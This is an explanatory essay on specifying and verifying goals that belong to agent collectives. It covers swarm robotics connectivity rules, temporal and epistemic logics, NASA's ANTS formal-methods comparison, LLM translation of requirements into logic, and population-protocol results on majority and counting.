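# Goals That Exist Only at the Level of an Agent Collective: How to Specify, Build and Verify Them

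## What makes a goal belong to a collective and not to its members?

A collective goal is a condition that a group can meet or miss but that no member can meet or miss alone. A fleet of small robots that has to stay within radio contact has such a goal, because only the fleet as a whole can be connected or split. A committee that has to count its votes correctly and a market that has to stay competitive also have collective goals. The group can fail even when every member does exactly what its instructions require.

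Much of the engineering work on this comes from swarm robotics, which gives a task to many simple and usually identical robots instead of one elaborate machine. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes the advantages as cost and fault tolerance, since simple robots are cheap to mass-produce and the mission can survive the loss of some. However, engineers program only the individual robots, and the swarm's behaviour results from how those robots interact.

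An *agent* is a robot, program or AI model that senses part of its surroundings and acts on its own. A *local rule* is an instruction that one agent can follow using only what it senses or what other agents tell it. "Turn round if fewer than five robots answer your call" is a local rule, but "Keep the swarm together" isn't, because no robot can see the whole swarm. *Swarm Engineering* (Kazadi, 2000) reserves the word "swarm" for agents that influence one another and so produce emergent behaviour, which results from their interactions and which nobody designed directly. Travellers in an airport get in each other's way, but Kazadi knew of no emergent behaviour among them and classes them as a "pseudoswarm".

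### From rules to group, and from group to rules

*Software Engineering for Collective Cyber-Physical Ecosystems* (Casadei, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems that run in opposite directions: the local-to-global and the global-to-local mapping problems.

The local-to-global problem is to predict what a group will do from the rules its agents follow. This is hard because the effect of one agent's action depends on what the others are doing at that moment, and their actions depend in turn on the first agent's. These interactions soon make it impossible to trace a result back to its causes. The general solution, according to Casadei and colleagues, is to run the system, or a simulation of it, and observe what the group does.

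Global-to-local design starts with the behaviour somebody wants from the group and looks for rules that will produce it. The wording of the goal can make this harder. In Kazadi's example, robots must gather scattered pucks into a single cluster, anywhere on the floor. The obvious instruction, to carry pucks from the small clusters to the biggest one, requires a robot to know where the clusters are and which is biggest, and these robots don't. Kazadi restates the task as a condition on how pucks move between clusters. More pucks must enter large clusters than leave them, and more must leave small clusters than enter them. Robots can meet that condition without a map.

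Kazadi called this way of working *swarm engineering*. The designer first finds a condition on the agents that guarantees the task, then builds any behaviour that satisfies it. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini proposed making it a discipline in *Towards dependable swarms and new discipline of swarm engineering*, which began as an invited talk at a 2004 workshop and set out a roadmap towards swarms that people could rely on. By 2013, when Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues published their survey *Swarm robotics*, the term covered everything from modelling and design to verification and maintenance.

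*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) says that the field still lacks general principles for designing swarms. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) lists the step from individual to group behaviour as a central challenge.

Designers don't have to write the local rules by hand, though. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores how things went, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The designer specifies the reward, and training produces the rules. Casadei and colleagues count reinforcement learning with several learners among the automatic methods for designing collective behaviour. The designer still has to choose a reward for each learner that serves the group's goal.

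An *LLM agent* is built from a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Software gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the actions it writes down, such as running code or sending a message, and feeds the results back to it. The agent's local rules are partly an instruction in ordinary language and partly whatever training has left in the network, which nobody can write out as a list.

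### When a goal splits into conditions on members

Here, a condition on a member concerns only that member's *view*, meaning what it does and what it senses or hears from others. Without this restriction, almost anything could pass for a condition on one member. For example, "Robot 3 belongs to a connected swarm" has robot 3 as its grammatical subject, but it states the goal of the whole swarm.

Take a group of n members and write vᵢ for the view of member i over a whole run. A goal *splits* if there is a list of tests T₁, …, Tₙ, one for each member, such that

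the group meets the goal exactly when T₁(v₁) and T₂(v₂) and … and Tₙ(vₙ) all hold.

"No robot may run out of battery" splits: check each battery. A collective goal is one for which no such list exists.

A failed run shows that a goal doesn't split into a list of tests, one per member, if each member's view in that run is one it could also have had in a successful run. Any view that occurs in a successful run has to pass its member's test, because otherwise the list would reject a success. Every test therefore passes in the failed run too, so no list of tests can be right.

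*Counting goals* concern how many members are in some state. An example is a goal that at least nine of ten robots reach a site. If robot A stays away and the other nine arrive, the group succeeds, so A's individual goal must allow it to stay away. The same is true of robot B. But if both stay away and the other eight arrive, every robot meets its individual goal and the group still fails. A designer could instead require every robot to arrive, which can be divided into individual goals and guarantees that the original goal is met. However, this requirement is stricter, and it gives up the tolerance for a broken robot that made a swarm attractive.

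*Structural goals* concern how the members are related to one another. The standard example is connectedness, which requires a chain of radio links between any two robots, through other robots if necessary. Such goals are harder to check than counting goals. If each of ten robots reports whether it is at the site, an overseer can add up the reports to get the answer. But if each robot reports how many neighbours it has, the overseer may still not know whether the swarm is connected. For example, six robots with two neighbours each could form a single ring or two separate triangles.

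*Outcome goals* compare what the group produces with some fact about the world, as when a swarm must pick the better of two sites by majority vote. A robot whose noisy readings favour the left site, and which votes left, has done its part whether or not left is better. A few misled voters do no harm. If most readings happen to mislead in the same direction, the group picks the wrong site, although each robot's readings and vote could equally have occurred in a run that went well. (Someone who already knows that left is better could simply require each robot to vote left. That person doesn't need the swarm.)

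A single goal can combine the three kinds, as in "at least nine tenths of the robots belong to one connected group". The members also don't have to be alike. The definition of a collective goal applies both to what Casadei and colleagues call *collectives*, such as a swarm of similar robots, and to what they call *composites*, such as a team of agents with very different abilities and a complex protocol between them.

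### The alpha algorithm

The alpha algorithm is a set of local rules for keeping a robot swarm together by radio alone. It grew out of a simpler case, which *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots* (Nembrini and Winfield, 2012) explains with two robots. Both drive forward, broadcasting and listening at intervals. When they drift out of range, each hears nothing and turns back. When they are in range again, each picks a new random heading. The pair wanders as if joined by an elastic band. Both have to turn, because if only one did, it would follow the other at the same speed and never catch up.

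With more robots, turning back after *every* lost link makes the swarm clump together. Hence a threshold, the Greek letter α, on the number of neighbours. Winfield, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*, give the rules as follows:

1. Drive forward by default.
2. At regular intervals, broadcast an "I am here" message and count the robots whose messages arrive. These are the neighbours.
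3. If the number of neighbours falls below α, make a 180° turn.
4. When the number recovers, turn to a random heading. Without this the swarm would collapse in on itself.
5. If the collision sensor, whose range is shorter than the radio's, detects another robot, steer away from it.

The robots need no map or position information, and no message travels further than one hop. Raising α gives a small, dense swarm, and lowering it gives a large, loose one. The goal, which Winfield and colleagues call coherence, is that any break in the connectivity of the whole network must last less than a set time. This is a structural goal with a time limit, and the five rules refer to a count of neighbours rather than to the goal itself.

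### Six robots

To see how good a substitute the count is, we can ignore movement for now and assume that each of six robots always keeps at least α neighbours.

With α = 1 they can form three separate pairs. Every robot has its neighbour, and the swarm is in three pieces.

With α = 2, the six robots can form either two separate triangles or one connected ring. Every robot counts exactly two neighbours in both arrangements, so no test on the counts can tell a connected swarm from a disconnected one. Identifying its neighbours wouldn't help a robot either, because hearing robots 2 and 3 is consistent with both arrangements. Connectedness therefore doesn't split under the definition above.

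With α = 3, the six robots must form a single connected swarm. A robot and its three neighbours make a group of at least four, so two separate groups would require at least eight robots.

The argument works for a swarm of any size. *Math 61-02* (2016), a Tufts University mathematics worksheet, proves that a network of n members is connected if each member has at least (n − 1)/2 neighbours. If the network were in two or more pieces, each piece would contain at least one member and all its neighbours, which makes at least 1 + (n − 1)/2 members. Two such pieces would have at least n + 1 members between them, more than the whole network has. For a swarm with an even number of robots, the bound can't be lowered, because if each robot has one neighbour fewer than it requires, the swarm can split into two equal halves in which each robot hears only the others in its half.

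| Robots in the swarm | Neighbours each robot needs for a guarantee | A possible split with one neighbour fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | two groups of 3 |
| 8 | 4 | two groups of 4 |
| 20 | 10 | two groups of 10 |
| 60 | 30 | two groups of 30 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | two groups of 5,000 |

So the local condition that suffices depends on the size of the swarm, which a robot following the alpha algorithm never learns. If two robots join the six and α stays at 3, the guarantee no longer holds, even though every robot still meets its condition. (Other properties, by contrast, hold for every swarm above a certain size, the emergence threshold.) In large swarms the guarantee is impossible. Winfield and colleagues point out that the number of neighbours a real robot can have is physically limited, and that the limit is the same for 100 robots as for 10,000. In a swarm of 10,000, each robot would need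 5,000 neighbours, which is impossible if the limit is a few dozen.

The bound describes the worst case, and swarms often stay connected with fewer neighbours. Six robots in a line are connected although the two at the ends have only one neighbour each. In Nembrini and Winfield's simulations, thresholds of six or more neighbours kept the swarm more or less coherent, although the counting argument requires ten for their swarms of 20 robots and thirty for their swarms of 60. But they found no guarantee of coherence, and the larger swarms succeeded less often, in 66% of runs compared with 85% for the smaller ones.

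Part of the shortfall is that a rule can fail to secure even its own local condition. Turning back doesn't always bring a robot's neighbours back, and in a simulated swarm with α = 5, Winfield and colleagues show several robots with only two or three neighbours. The other part, which the triangles illustrate, is that meeting the local condition doesn't guarantee a connected swarm. Two clusters may be connected by a single link, which graph theorists call a bridge. When the bridge breaks, the robots at its ends still have more than α neighbours on their own sides, so neither turns round, and the swarm splits even though every robot obeys its rules. Nembrini and Winfield expect such weak points to become more common as a swarm grows.

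The remedy, called the *beta algorithm*, is for neighbours to also send each other their lists of neighbours. A robot that loses contact with another checks how many of its remaining neighbours still hear the lost one, and turns back if the number is β or lower. If the lost link was a bridge, that number is zero, so both robots turn back. In simulation, a β of 2 was enough to keep the swarm coherent, and connectivity no longer dropped as the swarm grew. There is no proof, but these results suggest that the problem came more from robots relying only on a count of their neighbours than from the rules being local.

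Designers can easily make the same substitution when stating the goal as when writing the rules. To verify the alpha algorithm, Dixon and colleagues wrote one condition per robot in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, requiring the robot to reconnect every time it loses contact. They noticed that with α = 1 and four or more robots, a swarm that has split in two satisfies this requirement as long as the robots in each part keep in touch with one another. Their experiments used two or three robots, too few for that to happen. In later slides, *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon (2015) says the property "isn't exactly what we need".

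## How is a collective goal written down precisely?

*Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) contains a condition closely related to the one Dixon later judged not "exactly what we need". The paper sets out a way to give a swarm a *specification*, a precise statement of the behaviour a system must show. The designer formally describes what each robot may do and combines those descriptions into one of the whole swarm. The designer then states the desired group behaviour in the same language and tries to prove that it follows from the combined description.

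Their language was *linear temporal logic* (LTL). It treats a run of the system as an endless sequence of states, one per time step, and adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p, read "always p", means that p holds now and at every later step. ◇p, read "eventually p", means that p holds now or at some later step. The operators combine: □◇p means that p holds again and again without end, and ◇□p means that from some step onward p holds for good. Winfield and colleagues wrote down two properties they wanted from a swarm running the alpha algorithm:

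□◇ ∀i connected(i)

◇□ ∀i (robot i has at least k neighbours)

The sign ∀i means "for every robot i", and a robot is connected if it has at least one neighbour, meaning another robot within radio range. The first formula means "there will always be another moment when every robot has a neighbour". The second means "from some moment on, every robot has at least k neighbours".

The order of the symbols matters. The formula ∀i □◇ connected(i) means that each robot has a neighbour infinitely often, but the robots may never all have one at the same time. For example, if robot B keeps shuttling between A and C, which are far apart, each of the three has a neighbour infinitely often, but A or C is always without one.

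### "In one piece" is a different formula

Neither version of the first property guarantees that the swarm stays together. With α = 1, the value in the 2005 model, four robots can split into two pairs that never meet again, yet both versions hold forever. Dixon and colleagues later found the same problem in their own condition. Winfield and colleagues noticed the corresponding gap in their second property, which allows a swarm to break into subswarms of k + 1 robots. They offered the formulas as illustrations from work in progress.

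One way to write "the swarm is in one piece" is:

for every division of the robots into two non-empty groups, some robot in one group is within range of some robot in the other.

This condition implies that every robot has a neighbour, because one of the groups can be that robot alone. The four robots show that every robot can have a neighbour without the condition holding. The drawback is that the formula quantifies over *groups* of robots, and the number of ways to divide a swarm in two grows quickly, from 31 for six robots to 524,287 for twenty. By a standard result in logic, no single formula can express connectedness for swarms of every size if it quantifies only over individual robots and mentions only which pairs are in range.

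We abbreviate the condition as *one-piece*. The formula □◇ one-piece is still too weak for most missions, because it allows the swarm to stay split for any finite time before reuniting. The coherence goal, that any break must be short, is written □(one-piece now or within the next d steps).

### Possible futures, strategies and knowledge

An LTL formula describes one run at a time. *Branching-time logic* also describes the runs that could have happened, using A for "on every path", E for "on some path", F for "eventually" and G for "always". *A Survey of Requirements for COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies. Part II* (2021) contains a collective goal for a whole society, AF control-pandemic, which means "on every path, the pandemic is eventually under control". For a swarm, one might want AG EF one-piece, which means "whatever has happened so far, the swarm can still get back together". LTL can't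 express this, because the path that reunites the swarm may be one it never takes.

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) adds a way to say which agents can bring about a given future. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G p means that the agents in group A have a strategy that keeps p true whatever the other agents do. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) uses ATL to separate two meanings of "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". On the distributive reading, each rover can keep itself safe whatever the others do. On the collective reading, the rovers can keep out of danger if they act as a coalition. The distributive reading implies the collective one, since the rovers can all follow their individual strategies at once. The converse doesn't hold, because two rovers on a narrow ledge may be safe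 only if neither pushes the other.

Logics of knowledge, or *epistemic* logics, describe what agents can tell from where they are. Kᵢp, "robot i knows p", holds if p is true in every situation that robot i can't distinguish from the present one. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) combines this with quantifiers over agents in a formula for robots that must all reach a goal region:

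for all i and all j ≠ i: AG (halted(i) → Kᵢ in-goal(j))

Quantifiers over robots let a designer state a goal such as "Whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region" in one sentence. Without them, the designer would have to write a separate condition for each ordered pair of robots, 90 for ten robots, and revise the list when an eleventh is added.

A group can also have *distributed knowledge*, which is what its members could work out by pooling everything they know. It is written D with the group's name and is used in *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025). For example, if six robots are in a ring and each hears two others, no single robot knows that they form one connected network, but the group has distributed knowledge of it because their combined lists of neighbours reveal the ring. *Common knowledge* of p is more demanding, since it requires that everybody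 knows p, that everybody knows that everybody knows p, and so on. One formula in *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) concerns whether a drone group can make it common knowledge that if one drone has received an attack command, so has another.

A quantifier that is harmless in a collective goal can make a local rule depend on knowledge an agent cannot have. *Modelling Flocks of Birds and Colonies of Ants from the Bottom Up*, by De Nicola, Di Stefano and colleagues, describes a flock model in which each bird checks whether another is isolated, meaning that every other bird is farther from it than a distance δ. Formally, this check requires knowledge of the whole flock. De Nicola and colleagues argue that a real bird could just look, and they leave it to the user to judge whether other such conditions are realistic.

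### Chance

A swarm of robots that turn at random will occasionally separate by chance, and one such run is enough to refute "the swarm always stays together". A goal that includes a probability is often more sensible, and it requires a model that includes probabilities too.

A *Markov chain* is such a model. The system moves from state to state at random, with chances that depend only on its present state. Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, in *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, give one for a leader spacecraft in a planned NASA swarm:

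| State now | Chance of communicating next | Chance of reasoning next | Chance of processing data next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Processing data | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A leader that is processing data can't communicate at the next step. It can reason first and then communicate, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each state.

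*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) expresses bounds on such chances. The formula P≥0.25 [F≤2 communicating] means "with probability at least one quarter, the leader communicates within two steps", which is true of a leader that is processing data. For a collective goal, each state of the chain has to describe the whole swarm. The formula might then be P≥0.99 [G≤1000 one-piece], which means "with probability at least 99%, the swarm stays in one piece for the next thousand steps". *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a swarm of foraging robots among the systems that researchers have modelled with this logic.

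### Counts, patterns and scores

Some earlier swarm logics, as *Temporal Logic Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2021) points out, could require only that all robots or some robots visit a place. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, introduced the expression [p, m], which is true when at least m robots satisfy p. The goal that nine of ten robots reach a site then turns out to be two goals:

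[◇ at-site, 9]: "at least nine robots each get to the site at some time"

◇ [at-site, 9]: "at some time, at least nine robots are at the site together"

Only the second works if the robots have to lift something. Putting "not" in front of a count gives an upper limit, so "not [at-site, 6]" allows at most five robots at the site. Ordinary LTL can express counts by naming the robots, but the formulas get long. A formula for "at least five of a hundred robots" that lists every possible team of five has more than 75 million cases.

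Spatial logics describe how things are arranged in space. *Cloud Deployment Tradeoffs for the Analysis of Spatially-Distributed Systems of Internet-of-Things* (2020) explains an operator that holds at a point if a path leads from it to a target through points of a given kind. With a base station as the target, a designer can require that every robot be linked to the base by a chain of working robots. The whole group is then connected, because any two robots are linked through the base. Without a common target, the designer needs something like the operators in *Model Checking Spatial Logics for Closure Spaces* (2016), which describe properties of connected sets of points rather than of single points.

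More recent logics include this distinction in their syntax. *STL-GO* (2025) has operators that count how many of an agent's neighbours have a given property, and it can refer to several networks at once, such as who hears whom and who sees whom. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (2026) uses the same logic and evaluates some formulas at one agent and others over the joint system. A designer has to decide whether each requirement concerns one agent or the joint system.

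All these formulas are either true or false, which is sometimes too coarse. If one robot out of twenty strays, *one-piece* is false, just as it is when the swarm breaks in half. A score such as the share of robots in the largest connected group distinguishes the two cases, because it is 0.95 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Some logics have a built-in score. *Robotic Swarm Control from Spatio-Temporal Specifications* (2016) states patterns such as a checkerboard in a spatial logic and measures how strongly the swarm satisfies them, so that a planner can search for the arrangement with the highest score.

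### NASA's comparison for a thousand spacecraft

ANTS, the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm, was a NASA concept for sending about 1,000 spacecraft of roughly a kilogram each to the asteroid belt. Every worker would carry one instrument, rulers would choose which asteroids to study, and messengers would relay data. The swarm would be out of contact with Earth for long periods, so engineers might not notice an error after launch or be able to correct it.

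In *A Survey of Formal Methods for Intelligent Swarms*, Rouff, Truszkowski and colleagues (2004) reviewed the available formal methods, including temporal logic. They checked whether each method could describe concurrent processes and the algorithms inside them, had a mathematical basis and software tools, and had already been used for agents or swarms. They ruled out simulation because a bad behaviour may not appear in the runs that someone observes. They then tested four methods by writing partial specifications of an ANTS leader.

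| Method | What it handled well | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) | Messages between craft, and errors that depend on their timing | Any means of evaluating emergent behaviour |
| Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems (WSCCS) | Priorities and probabilities of actions, hence some prediction | A memory for goals, and effective tools for more than two agents |
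| X-Machines | A memory that tracks goals and the craft's picture of its surroundings | Much power to predict what several craft will do together |
| Unity Logic | Proofs about states and actions | Any account of why an agent chooses an action |

Rouff and colleagues concluded that the methods "alone are not sufficient" and proposed merging them, chiefly by combining the memory of X-Machines with the probabilities of WSCCS. They found that none of the four met two of the needs on their list, a way to determine whether goals have been met and a way to form new ones. The gap arises because the four methods are mainly languages for describing individual members. The CSP specification, for example, sets out in detail which messages a leader can receive, but the requirement that the craft's separate goals should add up to the mission's appears only as an English sentence beside the formulas. *Toward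 Formal Models and Languages for Verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* (De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso, 2018) compares languages that still have developers specify single robots and leave the group's behaviour to later analysis.

### From a sentence to a formula

Few people who want something from a swarm can write temporal logic, so researchers now use language models to translate requirements from English. Aruta and colleagues had experts write 1,100 English requirements with their ATL formulas. When a sentence could mean either "each" or "together", a translation counted as correct only if it included both readings. The best commercial model, shown a few examples, scored 0.86 on the test set, and a small open model trained on the data scored 0.84. These scores depend partly on another language model's judgments, which agreed with those of human experts on 82% of a sample chosen to include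 many disputed cases.

So roughly one translation in seven was wrong. The model checker (a program that searches all states of a model to decide whether a formula holds) rejects only badly formed input. It accepts a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, so someone who can read the formula still has to check what it means.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic to specify which orders of tasks are acceptable, and a language model to fill in the steps. Its missions include rules of the form □(event → ◇response), which means "whenever an event occurs, its response eventually follows". In simulated chemical-plant emergencies with 40 robots, the system completed 96% of tasks, against 76% for the best alternative. An operator still made 140 inputs during an 11-minute mission. The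 formulas concern tasks, which a scheduler then assigns to robots, so these results are weak evidence about whether the approach would work for goals that have to emerge from local rules.

### What a formula leaves out

A formula can state a threshold precisely even when nobody has justified the number. Winfield and colleagues leave k in their second property as a constant to be fixed in advance, yet the six-robot example showed that a difference of one neighbour can decide whether the swarm can split. "Nine tenths of the robots" is also unjustified if nine tenths was chosen only because it is a round number. A threshold is easier to defend when it comes from the task, for example when the load takes five robots to lift.

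A specification leaves out side effects unless somebody thought of them. Any way of controlling a pandemic, however harsh, satisfies the formula AF control-pandemic. *A Survey of Requirements for COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies. Part II* therefore treats privacy as a separate requirement, and formulas about who knows what can express it.

Goals stated as counts or averages also leave out what happens to individual members. Rouff and colleagues report that designers expected ANTS to lose 60 to 70 percent of its craft, and that a shortage of power might require killing off a worker. A natural goal for such a mission would be "At least 300 craft still work". But that goal would be met even if all 300 survivors carried the same instrument, and it doesn't specify which craft may be sacrificed. That may be fine for one-kilogram probes. Where the members are people, or belong to different owners,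 the specification also needs conditions that protect each member, such as ∀i □ unharmed(i). The collective goal doesn't imply these conditions, which can be tested separately for each member.

People may also disagree about what a swarm is for. A health agency may want to know about every infection, while a patient wants nobody to know about theirs. A logician can write both wishes as formulas and show that they conflict, but logic can't decide which one should give way. *Designing robot swarms* (2024) lists stakeholders' diverse interests among the unsolved parts of swarm design. Language-model agents can now question a user about goals and constraints and draft a detailed specification from the answers. Even so, the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that identifying stakeholders, drawing out their requirements and getting them to agree all need further research.

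## Which collective goals can simple agents reach at all?

A designer can precisely state a goal that no local rules can reach. For some kinds of very simple agents, theorists have proved which goals are unreachable. Such a proof covers every possible set of rules, so it can save a designer from a futile search. But it depends on assumptions about what the agents can remember, sense and tell apart. Changing one of these assumptions often makes the goal reachable, but with drawbacks.

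### Counting feverish birds

*Computation in Networks of Passively Mobile Finite-State Sensors* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2004) describes a hypothetical flock in which each bird carries a cheap sensor that detects fever. Two sensors can communicate only when their birds are close to each other, and nobody controls where the birds fly. The sensors must determine whether at least five birds have a fever.

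Each sensor sets a counter to 1 if its bird has a fever and to 0 if it doesn't. When two sensors meet, one counter takes the sum of the two and the other resets to 0. If the sum reaches five, both sensors go on alert, and so does every sensor that later meets one on alert. The flock can be any size, because no counter has to go above four.

In a *population protocol*, each agent is in one of a fixed number of states, however large the population is. Agents meet in pairs, and a single table of rules determines both agents' new states from their old ones. The agents are anonymous, so an agent can't tell whether it has met another one before. Either the meetings are random, with every pair equally likely, or an imaginary opponent chooses them. The opponent must be fair, which means that if the agents keep having the chance to reach a situation, they must eventually reach it. A protocol *stably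 computes* the answer to a yes-or-no question about the starting states if all agents eventually give the right answer and never change it again, even if none of them knows when this has happened.

### Sums, comparisons and remainders

A *predicate* is a yes-or-no question about how many agents start in each state. In *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues proved that when any two agents can meet, these protocols stably compute exactly the predicates definable in *Presburger arithmetic*, which allows adding and comparing whole numbers but not multiplying one unknown by another. Every such predicate can be built from two kinds of condition using "and", "or" and "not". One kind compares a weighted sum of the counts with a fixed number, and the other concerns the remainder when such a sum is divided by a fixed number, as in "the number of feverish birds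 is odd".

"At least 5% of the flock is feverish" is in the class. With F feverish birds and H healthy ones, it means 19F − H is at least 0. Multiplying by 19 is allowed because 19F is just F added to itself a fixed number of times. In the protocol, each feverish bird's sensor starts at +19 and each healthy bird's at −1. When two sensors meet, they pool their values, so positive and negative amounts cancel. "At least nine tenths of the robots are at the site" is in the class for the same reason.

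Simple agents can't compute whether the number of c's equals the number of a's times the number of b's. Angluin and colleagues conjectured this in 2004 but did not prove it. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives an informal reason. To multiply, the agents would have to add the number of b's once for every a, and finish each round of addition before starting the next. But an agent that has met no uncounted b for a long time can't tell whether any are left.

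Most shares and thresholds that a swarm designer would write down are still computable under this limit. Angluin and colleagues list "the number of a's is at most √2 times the number of b's" among the predicates outside the class, but the same statement with 1.414 in place of √2 is inside it. The theorem doesn't cover structural goals such as connectedness, because in a population where any agent can meet any other, a predicate can depend only on counts.

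Population protocols are also unusually easy to check. An algorithm can decide whether a given protocol computes a given predicate, whereas verification for an arbitrary number of agents is undecidable in general (Lomuscio and Pirovano, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*).

### Three votes for A, two for B

Majority voting is a comparison of two counts, so some protocol must compute it. Blondin, Cadilhac and colleagues (2026), in *Population Protocols over Ordered Agents*, describe one with four states. A vote is either strong (A or B) or weak (a or b), and an agent's answer is its letter, whether capital or small. All votes start out strong. Three rules do the main work:

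1. When A meets B, both become weak, giving a and b.
2. When A meets b, the b becomes a.
3. When B meets a, the a becomes b.

Here is one possible run with five agents:

| Meeting | The five agents afterwards | Strong A's minus strong B's |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A A A B B | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Third and fourth (rule 1) | A A a b B | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Third and fifth (rule 3) | A A b b B | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Second and fifth (rule 1) | A a b b b | 1 − 0 = 1 |
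| First and third (rule 2) | A a a b b | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| First and fourth (rule 2) | A a a a b | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| First and fifth (rule 2) | A a a a a | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Partway through, three of the five agents answer B, which is wrong. The run still ends correctly because the number in the last column never changes. Rule 1 removes one strong vote from each side, and the other two rules don't change the strong votes. As long as both sides have strong votes, fairness ensures that a strong A eventually meets a strong B, so the strong B's run out first and at least one strong A is left. It converts every remaining b, and no rule can then change an agent's answer back to B. The same argument works for any number of voters and a margin of one.

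After a tie, no strong votes remain, and the weak ones would stay mixed forever. Blondin and colleagues therefore add a fourth rule that turns a weak a into a weak b when the two meet, so a tie counts as "no majority for A".

Rule 1 changes both agents at once, which isn't possible if agents can only observe each other, as when a reader scans a passive radio tag and the tag doesn't register the scan. Angluin and colleagues proved that such agents can count up to a fixed limit but can't compare two counts, so they can't decide a majority vote.

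Mertzios, Nikoletseas and colleagues found a four-state majority protocol that works even when each agent can meet only its neighbours in a connected network (*Determining Majority in Networks with Local Interactions and very Small Local Memory*, 2014). Strong votes travel from agent to agent in this protocol. They also proved that no three-state protocol always gets the majority right.

But close votes can take a long time. For n agents that can all meet one another, *A population protocol for exact majority with O(log^{5/3} n) stabilization time* (2018) gives an upper bound on the expected time that is proportional to n log n divided by the margin. The bound is therefore a thousand times higher for a margin of one vote than for a margin of a thousand.

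### A faster vote that can go wrong

Three states are enough if some risk of error is acceptable. In the *approximate majority* protocol, which Aspnes describes, an agent is A, B or blank. When an A and a B meet, one of them, chosen at random, goes blank. When a blank agent meets an A or a B, it copies that vote. Both sides lose votes at the same rate, but a blank agent is more likely to meet a supporter of the majority, so the lead tends to grow. The n agents usually all agree after a number of meetings proportional to n log n, or about log n per agent.

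Nothing in this protocol stays constant to preserve the original result. In the five-agent example, all three A's can go blank before any of them recovers, and then B wins unanimously. B's total probability of winning, across all possible sequences of random meetings, is 5/16, or about 31%, even though A starts with the majority.

The risk is small when the lead is greater than roughly √n, according to *A time and space optimal stable population protocol solving exact majority* (2021). For 10,000 agents √n is 100, so a lead of ten votes gives no assurance. The outcome also depends on which agents can meet. Mertzios and colleagues constructed networks on which the three-state protocol very probably picks the minority, even when only about log n of the n agents start in it.

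A designer can get both speed and certainty by giving each agent more memory. The 2021 protocol always identifies the majority correctly in time proportional to log n, but the number of states each agent needs also grows as log n.

### Getting past Presburger arithmetic

Agents couldn't multiply because they couldn't tell when a round of addition was over. If meetings are random, they can make a good guess. Aspnes explains how a single *leader* can spread the question "Is there an uncounted b?" like a rumour, which reaches every agent in a time proportional to log n. Any uncounted b starts a rumour in reply. If no reply comes within a generous waiting time, the leader starts the next round. Occasionally the wait is too short and the product is wrong. The chance of this can be very small but not zero, because a protocol that was always right with random meetings would also be right when a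 fair opponent chose the meetings, and no protocol can compute products in that case.

A leader by itself doesn't enlarge the class of stably computable predicates, because the agents can elect one themselves. They all start as leaders, and whenever two leaders meet, one steps down. Having a leader mainly saves time, but the election uses up some of the time saved, since it takes about n² random meetings, or a million for 1,000 agents. *Efficient Stable Word-RAM Simulation by Population Protocols* (Gąsieniec, Grodzicki and Stachowiak, 2026) cites a proof that no stable election with a fixed number of states is substantially faster.

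Gąsieniec and colleagues compute products without lasting error by giving each agent more states. Their protocol can run general programs on the counts, and its running time and number of states grow only as a power of log n, where n is the population size. But the designer must know n approximately in advance, and any agent must be able to meet any other.

Blondin and colleagues show that agents that can compare serial numbers when they meet can answer questions about order, such as whether the agent in the middle started with the letter a. But no algorithm can decide for every such protocol whether it always settles on an answer, although such an algorithm exists for protocols with anonymous agents.

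All these results assume that no agent breaks down. Suppose six birds are feverish and one sensor has collected a count of four. If that sensor fails, the remaining counts add up to two and the alarm never goes off, although five feverish birds still have working sensors. *Monadic Presburger Predicates have Robust Population Protocols* (2026) proves that protocols with the best possible tolerance of such failures exist for every Presburger predicate about a single count. In the worst case, however, the number of states must grow at least double-exponentially.

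### A ring of cells that can't take a vote

A *cellular automaton* is an arrangement of cells, here a ring, that all update at the same time. Each cell applies the same rule to its own state and the states of the cells within a fixed distance. In the *density classification* task, every cell starts as 0 or 1, and the ring has to become all 1s if most cells started as 1 and all 0s if most started as 0. The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority state among itself and its two neighbours, fails because two adjacent 1s always give each other a majority and so never change, even if every other cell is 0.

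Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule solves density classification for every starting pattern on rings of every size. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives a short proof, which begins by showing that a perfect rule could never change the number of 1s.

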